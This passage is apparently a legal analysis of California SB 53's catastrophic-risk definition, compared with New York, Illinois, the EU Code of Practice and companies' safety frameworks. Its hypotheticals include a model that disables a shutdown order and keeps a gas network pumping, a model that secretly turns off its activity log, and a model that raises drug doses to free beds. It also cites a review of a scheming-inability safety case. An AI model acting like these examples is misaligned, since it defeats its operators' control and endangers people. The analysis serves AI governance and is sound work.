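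- Researchers who are testing a model prompt it to create a worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. This is probably outside, because the worm is a separate program and the pathway concerns what the model itself does.

According to the article, the developer would plausibly be liable for negligence in all three cases under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. SB 53's pathway is therefore narrower than the tort law that already applies to developers.

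Oddly, the wording also excludes an attack from this pathway if the criminal checks his AI agent's work at every stage, but includes the same attack if he leaves the agent to run unattended. The legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a danger in its findings, and that phrase describes both cases. Much will depend on how courts interpret "meaningful". A court could easily find that a person who clicks "approve" 900 times an hour without reading the requests is present but not supervising the agent.

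Another problem is that crimes usually require a particular state of mind. SB 1047 compared the model to a human "with the necessary mental state", but SB 53 omits those words. If an unsupervised model that sets drug doses in a hospital killed 60 patients in one night through a software error, the human equivalent might be involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list. If the model had raised the doses because its records showed that deaths free up beds, the human equivalent would be murder. The developer would therefore have to find out why the model acted as it did, which is often difficult.

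The definition also omits arson. If an unsupervised model running a warehouse's robots deliberately burned $2 billion of stock, the fire would not meet the definition unless the model had also hacked something or evaded control. The July draft would have included the fire because it covered every "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson.

### Evading control

The third pathway applies when a model evades the control of its developer or user. Suppose the operator of a gas network orders the model that runs it to shut down, and the model disables the command and keeps pumping until an explosion kills 70 people. The definition covers this explosion, but would not cover it if the model had obeyed every order and misjudged the pressure. The findings refer to "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but a malfunction qualifies only if it fits one of the pathways.

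Thieves who copy a model's weights take it out of the developer's control, but the model has not evaded anything. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are harder to classify. The model does break the developer's restrictions, but it does so because of the user's prompt, so in the ordinary sense of "evade" the user did the evading. A developer could reasonably leave jailbreaks out of this pathway, though a jailbroken model that gives expert help with a weapon would still fall under the weapons pathway.

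The incident only has to "involve" a model that evades control. If a model secretly switched off its activity log and then made an unrelated, fatal mistake, a literal reader could say the incident involved evasion. A court would more likely require some connection between the evasion and the deaths, for example that engineers missed the mistake because the log was off.

### Open and closed lists

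SB 53's list of pathways is closed, so a harm that arises any other way does not count, however severe. SB 1047's list was open because its last item covered "other grave threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the harms the bill named.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creation or use of a weapon that causes mass casualties | Expert-level assistance | Expert-level assistance |
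| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Any attack the model conducts or assists | Any attack the model carries out unsupervised |
| Other crimes | Any crime in the Penal Code that the model commits autonomously and that injures someone or harms or steals property | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, unsupervised |
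| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Other grave threats | Included | Not included | Not included |

SB 1047's residual clause would probably have covered the truck bomb. Courts often limit general words at the end of a list to things of the same kind as the listed items, a canon known as *ejusdem generis*, and a bomb that kills 168 people closely resembles a weapon that causes mass casualties. A stolen election is less similar to the listed harms. It might threaten "public safety and security", but the clause required severity comparable to mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and there is no obvious way to measure a stolen election against either.

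Supporters of open lists argue that legislators cannot predict which dangers a new technology will create. For example, SB 1047's June 2024 list had no separate entry for a model that evades control, but SB 53 named that danger a year later. A closed list written in 2024 could have missed it. California's annual review of SB 53 will not fill such gaps because it does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

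The argument for a closed list is that developers need to know in advance what the law requires. A company can test whether its model helps people make nerve agents, but it cannot test for "other grave threats", and after a disaster almost any cause looks like one it should have considered. This argument was especially strong against SB 1047, which contained an open clause. That bill would have barred a developer from training a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual certifications under penalty of perjury. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe and publish their own practices, so an open clause would do less damage there.

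A legislature could also keep the list closed but let an agency add pathways by regulation, with each addition applying only to later conduct. Developers would have notice, and the state could respond to a new danger without waiting for a new statute. The agency might add pathways for political reasons, but requiring it to publish its evidence and letting courts review its decisions would limit that. This seems better than either a permanently closed list or a residual clause.

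### Foreseeable and material risks

SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material" but defines neither word. Tort law has long used foreseeability to limit liability, so defendants usually do not have to pay for injuries that nobody could have expected. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. They also point out that warnings from experts and AI companies make misuse easier to foresee. A developer that has published a capability threshold for biological weapons would struggle to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable.

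The risks a developer can foresee also change over time. If a competitor reports that models of a certain size can disable their own monitoring, that previously obscure risk becomes foreseeable for every company with a similar model.

"Material" could refer to how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or both. American securities law offers a precedent. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude. On that approach, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people (10 expected deaths) is material, while a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an attack that kills 60 (0.00006 expected deaths) probably is not. If "material" meant only "likely", the definition would leave out the rare, very large disasters that the legislature had most in mind.

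Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines "critical risk" as "foreseeable and non-trivial". To exclude a risk under that wording, a developer would have to show that the risk was trivial. The word "material" leaves more room to exclude a risk that is small but not negligible.

### Material contribution and ordinary causation

The developer must also "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Ordinary negligence law generally requires more. California's standard jury instruction defines a cause as a "substantial factor" in the harm, and that factor must be more than remote or trivial. Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it.

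The difference matters when attackers might have succeeded anyway. Suppose that each group of attackers has a 20 per cent chance of making a working chemical weapon on its own and a 30 per cent chance with a model's help, and that the help never causes a group to fail that would have succeeded without it. Of 100 groups that use the model, 30 will succeed, and 20 of those would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in any one attack is therefore one in three. A victim who sued would have to prove that the model more likely than not made the difference, and on this evidence she would lose. But the model raised the groups' chance of success by half, which is hard to call immaterial.

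British courts have used a similar phrase this way. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust, only some of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that part of the dust had materially contributed to the disease, and it treated any more than negligible contribution as material. A California court would not have to follow that decision, but the reasoning suits a statute that addresses future risks instead of assigning blame for an injury.

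Tort law and SB 53 also treat an attacker's crime differently. In tort law, a third party's crime can count as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant from liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to allow this only if the misuse was unforeseeable, although some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. Under SB 53, an attacker's crime cannot excuse the developer in this way. Nearly everyone who uses a model to make a nerve agent is committing a crime, so the weapons pathway would cover almost no cases if it did.

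The case is harder when a company publishes its model's weights and someone else then strips out the safeguards and retrains the model on weapons data. SB 1047 addressed this directly by counting dangerous capabilities that appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate them. SB 53 has no such rule. The release would probably still contribute materially if the original model supplied most of the skill. If the retraining supplied nearly all of it, the developer could argue that it had contributed little more than a starting point.

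### The single-incident requirement

The definition covers casualties and property damage "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". This phrase could be read as limiting only the property damage or the casualties as well. Goodwin applies the limit to both. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* puts a comma after "50 people", which suggests that only the property damage has to come from a single incident.

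Courts interpret such sentences using conventions called canons of interpretation. Under the last-antecedent rule, a closing phrase normally limits only the words just before it, which here are the words about property. In *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), the California Supreme Court added that a comma before such a phrase suggests it applies more widely, and SB 53 has no comma there. The competing series-qualifier canon applies the phrase to the whole list if it fits each item equally well, and deaths can arise from a single incident just as property damage can. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally, which supports limiting only the words about property, because that reading makes the definition broader.

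The strongest evidence that the phrase also limits deaths is that it contains the pathways. If it limited only property damage, a risk to more than 50 lives would not have to involve any of the pathways. A developer would then have to consider every foreseeable way its model might contribute to 51 deaths, from bad medical advice to badly designed road junctions, and a risk from nerve agents would have to fit a pathway only if the harm was property damage. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that. A court could try to drop the word "single" for deaths and keep the pathways, but nothing in the sentence supports doing so.

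The drafting history supports the same reading, because the drafters removed the July draft's words about a scheme or course of conduct. SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks had referred to "multiple related incidents", so California's drafters knew how to include a series of events. A court should therefore apply the single-incident limit to casualties as well as property.

The table assumes that an unsupervised model commits the frauds, and that no pathway applies to the separate medical errors.

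| Case | If the phrase limits only property damage | If it limits casualties too |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 frauds of $100,000 each | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10,001 such frauds in one automated operation | Covered if the operation is one incident | Covered if the operation is one incident |
| 60 deaths in a year from separate medical errors | Covered | Not covered |
| 60 deaths in the year after one release of a biological weapon | Covered | Covered |

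The 10,000 frauds total exactly $1 billion, and the law requires more than that, so they fall short even if a court adds them together. One more fraud would put the total over the threshold, and a court would then have to decide whether 10,001 frauds can form one incident. They probably can if a model sends all the false invoices in a single night as part of one plan, but probably not if it cheats a different company every hour for 14 months. SB 1047 would have covered both cases, because its clause on autonomous crime required at least $500 million in damage and did not mention incidents.

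Deaths must arise from a single incident to count, but they do not have to happen together. If attackers released anthrax once and 60 people died over the following year, all the deaths would arise from that release. If 60 patients died after the same chatbot gave them different pieces of bad advice, their deaths would have no such event in common. Lawyers might describe the chatbot's training as the incident, but then almost anything a model did could count as a single incident, and the word "single" would have little effect.

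Insurance disputes show how hard it can be to count events. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center was insured for about $3.5 billion per "occurrence" when two aircraft hit the towers 17 minutes apart in 2001. In 2004, one jury found that the attack was one occurrence under some insurers' policies, and another jury found that it was two under other insurers' policies, which had different terms. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court would have little more guidance than those juries did.

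### Publicly available information

The first exclusion covers risk from information that a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model that outputs a page from a chemistry textbook adds little danger, because people can already read the page in the book.

The exclusion applies less clearly to a model that gathers facts from 40 published papers and arranges them into a usable plan for a weapon, but the plan should still fall within the definition. The developer could argue that every fact was already public, but nobody has published the plan itself, with its choice and order of facts, in a similar form. The developer's reading would also leave almost nothing in the weapons pathway, since experts have published much of what they know, and courts prefer to give every part of a statute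 some effect.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view of scattered information in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about a man's criminal record. The individual entries were public in courthouses around the country, but the Court held that a compiled record affected his privacy in a way the separate entries did not. The reasoning is stronger for weapons, where most of a novice's difficulty may be in finding and combining the right facts.

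The exclusion for publicly accessible information probably covers a model's translation of a Russian manual that anyone can download, even if the user could not have read the original, because the content is much the same. It is less clear whether a stolen manual on a hidden website is "publicly accessible". SB 1047, in the version that the legislature passed, excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere, so its exclusion would not cover material on most hidden websites. Real-time troubleshooting is clearly not excluded. If a model looks at a photograph of a failed experiment and explains what went wrong, no public source contains that answer. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply to an agent that orders the chemicals or operates the laboratory equipment.

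The exclusion requires a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. But if someone posts the rival's answer on a website, the website is, on a literal reading, a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion would then cover more information as more machine-written instructions appeared online. A court could close this gap by looking at where the information originally came from.

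### Federal activity and other software

The second exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US Air Force used a frontier model in a lawful military operation that killed 60 people, the risk of those deaths would not count. The exclusion does not mention state police or foreign governments, including allies, so risks from their use of a model could still count.

Because the exclusion covers only "lawful" federal activity, a company that supplies a military agency may have to judge in advance, without seeing classified orders, whether the agency's operations will be legal. If a model evaded control during a lawful federal project and killed 60 bystanders, the government could argue that the exclusion applies because the risk came from its lawful activity. But the evasion was not part of the government's plan, and the act's liberal-construction clause supports keeping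 that risk in the definition.

Under a separate and potentially broader provision in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract that barred a company from disclosing its tests of a classified system could override the duty to summarise those tests for the state, even if the tests had found a catastrophic risk.

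The third exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" when the model did not materially contribute. It mostly repeats the causal requirement, but it clarifies cases where a model is a small part of a larger system. If a gang's own ransomware breaks into a hospital and encrypts its files, and a model only corrects the spelling of the ransom note, the exclusion applies. It does not apply if the model finds the weakness and plans the attack, and the other software only provides a command line. When two companies' models share the work equally, both can contribute materially, because a material contribution does not have to be the main cause.

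SB 1047 treated a model combined with other software as a "derivative model" and required the original developer's safety protocol to address the risks of such derivatives. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can start from the model's own contribution to a harm.

### New York and Illinois

The three states' definitions are nearly identical, so courts in one state are likely to consider how courts in another have interpreted them, although they do not have to follow those interpretations. The laws differ in the provisions around the definitions.

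Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's original definition of critical harm as covering weapons and autonomous conduct. The amendment added evasion of control as a separate pathway. It also removed a rule on harm that another person inflicts with a model. Under that rule, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

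The amended text from the New York State Senate preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer could use this argument in a lawsuit after an attack, but the clause does not change the definition of catastrophic risk, so the developer could not leave terrorism out of its framework on the grounds that terrorists would be responsible. California's act has no equivalent clause. The New York text makes exceptions for academic research and a public computing consortium, but not for conflicts with federal contracts.

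Under all three laws, giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly also excludes access mainly for "researching" a model. A company that lets a university study how its model reasons may therefore be deploying the model in California but not in Illinois. The risk would usually still fall under the Illinois definition, which also covers development, storage and use, but the company would not have to publish a transparency report in Illinois before the university began its work.

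## What a developer's risk assessment must cover

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by potential harm to people and property. A developer cannot directly test whether a model will cause more than 50 deaths, so it has to identify an ability that could lead to that outcome and measure that ability before release. SB 53 leaves most of the steps in this analysis to the developer, while the EU's Code of Practice sets more conditions on them.

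### From an outcome to a test

The reasoning has six steps. For the earlier example of a nerve agent, they might look like this:

1. Outcome. A chemical weapon kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.
2. Scenario. Three people, one of whom has a chemistry degree, make a nerve agent in a rented garage and release it in a railway station.
3. Capability threshold. The developer decides how able a model has to be before it makes that scenario materially more likely. It might choose the point at which the model finds mistakes in failed experiments as reliably as a trained chemist.
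4. Test. Chemists write 100 descriptions of failed experiments, and the developer compares the model's corrections with those of specialists.
5. Mitigation. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or checking who its customers are.
6. Remaining risk. The developer estimates how often attackers would still get useful help, and decides whether to release the model.

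*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends linking the test to the mitigation with an if-then rule. If a model reaches a set score on a measure of danger, the safeguards must reach a set score on a measure of protection. In the example, the developer might promise to block 998 of every 1,000 dangerous requests once the model matches the chemists on 80 of the 100 problems. Without a required protection score, almost any safeguard could satisfy the developer's promise.

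SB 53 defines the outcome a developer must consider and limits the scenarios to three pathways: weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, and models that evade control. The developer chooses the capability threshold. Section 22757.12(a)(2), in AGORA's copy, refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and allows several tiers, but does not specify any. The act also does not name a test, a pass mark or a maximum amount of remaining risk.

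Legislatures have good reasons to leave thresholds to developers. Tests go out of date quickly, because questions that separated strong models from weak ones two years ago may be easy for all of them now. A developer also knows more about its own model than a legislature does. But a company in a hurry can choose a threshold that its next model will not reach.

The act's wording limits this freedom a little. A developer must use its thresholds to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" as the statute defines it. Suppose a developer's only threshold for weapons is the ability to design a new pandemic virus. Its model could help the three people in the garage without coming near that threshold. California's attorney general could then argue that the developer's framework was incomplete, because its weapons threshold was set for a much larger disaster than the one in the statute.

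The assessment must also cover models that the public cannot use. A framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years. In the nerve agent example, it could publish the model's score and withhold the 100 problems.

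### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice of July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

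A provider that signs the Code must always assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These include accidents as well as attacks. A model can contribute by making an attack much easier to carry out or much more damaging.
- Loss of control. People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Unlike SB 53's third pathway, this does not require a minimum number of victims.
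- Cyber offence. The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. It does not matter whether a person supervises them, whereas SB 53 covers only unsupervised ones.
- Harmful manipulation. The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. SB 53 has no equivalent.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It starts with the five protected interests in the Act's definition and a list of examples, which include public mental health, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, and concentration of power. It then checks whether each possible risk meets the definition's other requirements, such as the link to the most advanced capabilities. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk but are not required.

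Suppose a provider considers whether its chatbot could make large numbers of teenagers emotionally dependent on it. This is a risk to public mental health, so it belongs on the initial list. If users become no more dependent on the newest model than on older ones, the provider can probably remove this risk at the next stage. The provider could not remove cyber offence that way, because the Code already classifies that risk as systemic.

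For every risk that remains, the provider writes scenarios and gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and interviews with experts. It tests the model, partly with open-ended exercises meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. It then models the risk by working out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a description such as "unlikely" and "high impact". After release, the provider must keep monitoring the model.

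The provider must also decide in advance what risk it will accept. For each specified risk, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Without an unreached tier, the provider would have no threshold for judging the next model. The provider must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier that its models have reached so far.

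Acceptance criteria must include a safety margin, because a test may miss some of what a model can do. Suppose a tier begins at 50 per cent on a test, and similar tests have underestimated models by up to 10 percentage points. A cautious provider would treat a score of 40 per cent as reaching the tier. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that the provider repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

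| Step | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fixed by the statute, with figures | Four specified risks, plus others the provider identifies; no figures |
| Scenario | Three pathways; the developer supplies the details | The provider writes scenarios for each risk |
| Capability threshold | The developer's choice | The provider's choice, but measurable, with at least one tier not yet reached |
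| Test | The developer's choice | The provider's choice, but at least state of the art |
| Mitigation | The developer describes and applies its own | The provider's choice, but strong enough to resist attempts to defeat it |
| Remaining risk | The developer reviews it before release | The provider sets and justifies a limit, adds a safety margin and may not proceed above it |

The Code therefore also leaves the numbers to providers. It improves on SB 53 by requiring a provider to write the numbers down, justify them to the EU's AI Office and measure its model against them. But because it describes outcomes without figures, it gives providers less guidance on how large a disaster each tier should prevent.

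### Severity levels in developers' own frameworks

Several companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required one, and some of these set much higher thresholds for harm than SB 53 does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, about 40 times the minimum in SB 53, and "hundreds of billions" is at least 200 times its property threshold. An attack that killed 300 people would meet the statute's threshold but not the framework's.

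The two definitions also cover different financial losses. If a cyberattack cost businesses $300 billion in lost sales, those losses would count as economic damage under OpenAI's definition but probably not as property damage under SB 53.

OpenAI adds in a footnote that it deals with many lesser harms in other ways, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention. The bar still affects which abilities receive a threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions for a danger: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Suppose an unsupervised model controlled a fleet of delivery vans and deliberately drove them into crowds. It might kill 80 people, which is enough for SB 53's second pathway, but it could hardly kill thousands, so a developer that used only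 the five conditions would not set a threshold for this ability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 with the new laws in mind, defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from the development, storage, use or deployment of its most advanced models. This wording is close to SB 53's. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework uses the same figures as SB 53 for deaths and property damage and, like SB 53, counts only harm from a single incident. If that is right, OpenAI's definition no longer differs from SB 53's on these points.

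The gap may persist in the company's thresholds. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious risks, and the new one as an application of the relevant parts. This probably matters little for weapons, because OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, whether the attack would kill 60 people or 6,000. But a lower figure in the definition changes nothing for abilities that the older framework never tracked, such as control of the delivery vans, until OpenAI adds a matching threshold.

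Other developers have not closed the gap with a number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the wording of three companies' frameworks side by side:

| Framework | Severity | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026, as reported | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
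| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | "Catastrophic damages"; a higher tier for damage far beyond COVID-19 | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No |

"Catastrophic damages" and harm "at severe scale" could both include the attack on the railway station, but neither phrase makes clear whether it does. Anthropic's higher tier clearly excludes the attack. COVID-19 has killed more than 7 million people by official counts, over 100,000 times the casualty threshold in SB 53.

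Anthropic's policy has also had no threshold for cyberattacks since version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. However, the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that the company published for California's SB 53 in December 2025 covers cyber offence. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has one document for the law and another for its own policy, and a reader who consulted only one could misjudge what the company assesses.

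Vague severity levels are common in companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on the group of criteria on risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. This was often because the company used words like "severe" in its thresholds without saying how to measure them. Anterola and colleagues report that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 company policies it covers.

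Most of the 12 companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. SB 53 gives them little reason to improve, since its list of pathways is closed. The Code addresses the problem more directly by requiring open-ended testing.

### Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm"

Missing figures make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review in which six people each spent about a day a week examining Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

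Google DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm. Elsewhere, the company had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers answered that society has not agreed on this, so the company has to specify the scale of harm it means. They could not assess a claim of safety without knowing what the model was supposed to be unable to do.

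The reviewers therefore wrote their own definition, based on the literature: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The dollar figure matches SB 53's, but the lowest number of deaths is about twice as high, so an incident with 70 deaths would be catastrophic under the statute but not under the reviewers' definition.

The choice of definition affects which evidence counts. The reviewers cited two ordinary accidents to show that severe harm does not require unusual stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike's accident meets the reviewers' own definition, but Knight Capital's losses were less than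 half the amount required. It is doubtful that even CrowdStrike's accident would qualify under SB 53, because much of the loss was lost business, not property damage.

Google DeepMind reasonably argues that a company should not decide alone how many deaths count as severe harm. But legislators in three states have now chosen a figure, and developers can use it as a common reference even if they disagree with it. A reviewer can then dispute a developer's evidence without having to guess what the developer is claiming.

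### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company could share. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm, which for each type of attack is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that a model adds is the difference between the total with the model and the total without it.

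Ransomware attacks on large companies show how the calculation works. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at an average cost of $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. It then considers a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model would add 5,000 attempts, with a 60 per cent chance of success:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

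The 60 per cent comes from a test in which the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. The extra harm from ten types of attack adds up to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an ordinary paid service. To reduce this to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 67.9) of what it would be under public access.

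The estimated extra harm depends heavily on who can use the model. Publishing the weights would double it to about $136 billion, ordinary safety filters would reduce it to $39 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Most of the inputs, including the effects of each form of access, are the paper's own assumptions. The baseline is scaled to an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures also exclude any benefit from defenders' use of AI. Even if defenders cancelled all the extra harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion about public access is more reliable than the exact total.

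The paper takes its $1 billion benchmark from SB 53 but acknowledges that its own total is not directly comparable. The total covers a year of attacks, while SB 53 requires the damage to come from a single incident. About 73 per cent of the total comes from phishing, invoice scams and other crimes that cost each victim comparatively little.

The difference is very large on the paper's own numbers. Only two of the ten types of attack have an average loss above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on a national scale. The model would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two types a year, or one every 380 years, and roughly $10 million in expected harm. Attacks on software suppliers average $500 million in losses, and some would also exceed the threshold. But SB 53 excludes any cyberattack that a person meaningfully supervises, unless another pathway applies.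 A developer could accept every figure in the paper and still report only a small catastrophic risk from cyberattacks under California's definition.

Under the paper's proposed threshold, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated attack at a rate reliably above zero, within a fixed computing budget. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. Two models released in April 2026 had passed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, and the company classified it as "High" and restricted some access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but the company's policy had no cyber threshold. The best argument for a shared threshold is that it would have treated both models alike.

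Anterola and colleagues could not produce a number for biology because, unlike countable cyberattacks, there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks from which to estimate N, P or h. The paper instead breaks P into stages that an attacker has to complete. If the chances are 90 per cent for planning, 20 per cent for getting the materials, 20 per cent for preparing the weapon and 30 per cent for releasing it, the attacker has about a 1.1 per cent chance of success overall. A model that makes planning certain raises this only to 1.2 per cent, while one that triples the chance of preparing the weapon raises it to 3.2 per cent.

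A test of textbook knowledge is therefore a poor measure of the risk if lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle. Trials in which people use a model to plan the whole process are more informative but hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The samples were small and the company published no margins of error, so Opus 4.5's true effect may have been above 2.

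The paper also finds that the companies' biological thresholds don't match the statute. The companies wrote theirs with mass-casualty attacks in mind, so a shared threshold at that level could miss an attack with 60 victims that the statute covers. The paper acknowledges this and treats its proposal as a complement to SB 53.

Their third threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Because faster research has no single pathway to harm, they set the threshold at a rate of progress at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Scores on a combined benchmark index suggest that Anthropic's models were improving by about 43.6 points a year when Mythos Preview appeared, compared with 16.4 earlier, or 2.7 times as fast. None of the state laws lists faster research as a pathway to harm, so a developer that assesses it goes beyond the statutory definition. The EU Code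 does list it as a possible source of systemic risk.

### One model under both definitions

Suppose a large frontier developer has built a model called Heron. It plans to release Heron in California and the EU, and it has signed the Code of Practice. Its tests produce four findings:

- Biology. With Heron's help, 12 of 50 science graduates write a plan for growing a dangerous virus that experts consider workable. Only 3 of 50 manage it with the internet alone. Virologists rate Heron's advice on failed experiments as highly as their own.
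- Cyber intrusion. Working alone, Heron takes over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer's previous model never succeeded.
- Persuasion. After a ten-minute conversation with Heron, 9 per cent of people change which party they intend to vote for. With the previous model, 4 per cent did.
- Petty fraud. Heron writes fake invoices that would cheat a small business out of $400 on average. Older models do almost as well.

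The biology finding belongs in both the SB 53 and EU assessments. Under SB 53, Heron's advice on failed experiments falls within the weapons pathway, but the developer still has to assess whether the graduates could carry out their plan, since the test covered only the first stage. The developer can leave out of its SB 53 assessment the risk that an honest researcher follows Heron's advice and causes a laboratory accident, because no weapon is involved. The EU assessment also has to cover that risk, because the Code includes accidents.

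Cyber intrusion is harder to classify under SB 53. Taking over one company's network would usually cost far less than $1 billion, so the developer has to consider worse targets, such as a software supplier whose customers include hundreds of hospitals. If Heron could plausibly attack such a supplier without supervision and cause enough deaths or damage, the risk counts as catastrophic. Hackers who direct Heron at each step are probably the more likely attackers, but the developer may leave them out under SB 53, though not in the EU.

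The developer can omit persuasion from its SB 53 assessment. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop assessing new models for persuasion and manipulation before release. OpenAI later signed the Code, under which harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that a provider must assess. In a million conversations, Heron would change 50,000 more votes than its predecessor, about as many as it took to reverse the close election in the earlier example. The EU assessment would need to define tiers by a measure of this ability, perhaps the share of people who change their vote, with at least one tier above Heron's result.

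The developer will probably be able to exclude petty fraud under both SB 53 and the Code. At $400 a victim, Heron would have to cheat more than 2.5 million businesses in a single incident, without supervision, to exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Under the Code, the developer would put fraud on its initial list as a possible threat to economic security. It could then remove fraud from the list because older models pose nearly the same risk, but it should record the reason in case the AI Office asks.

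| Finding | SB 53: must contain | SB 53: may omit | EU Code: must contain | EU Code: may omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
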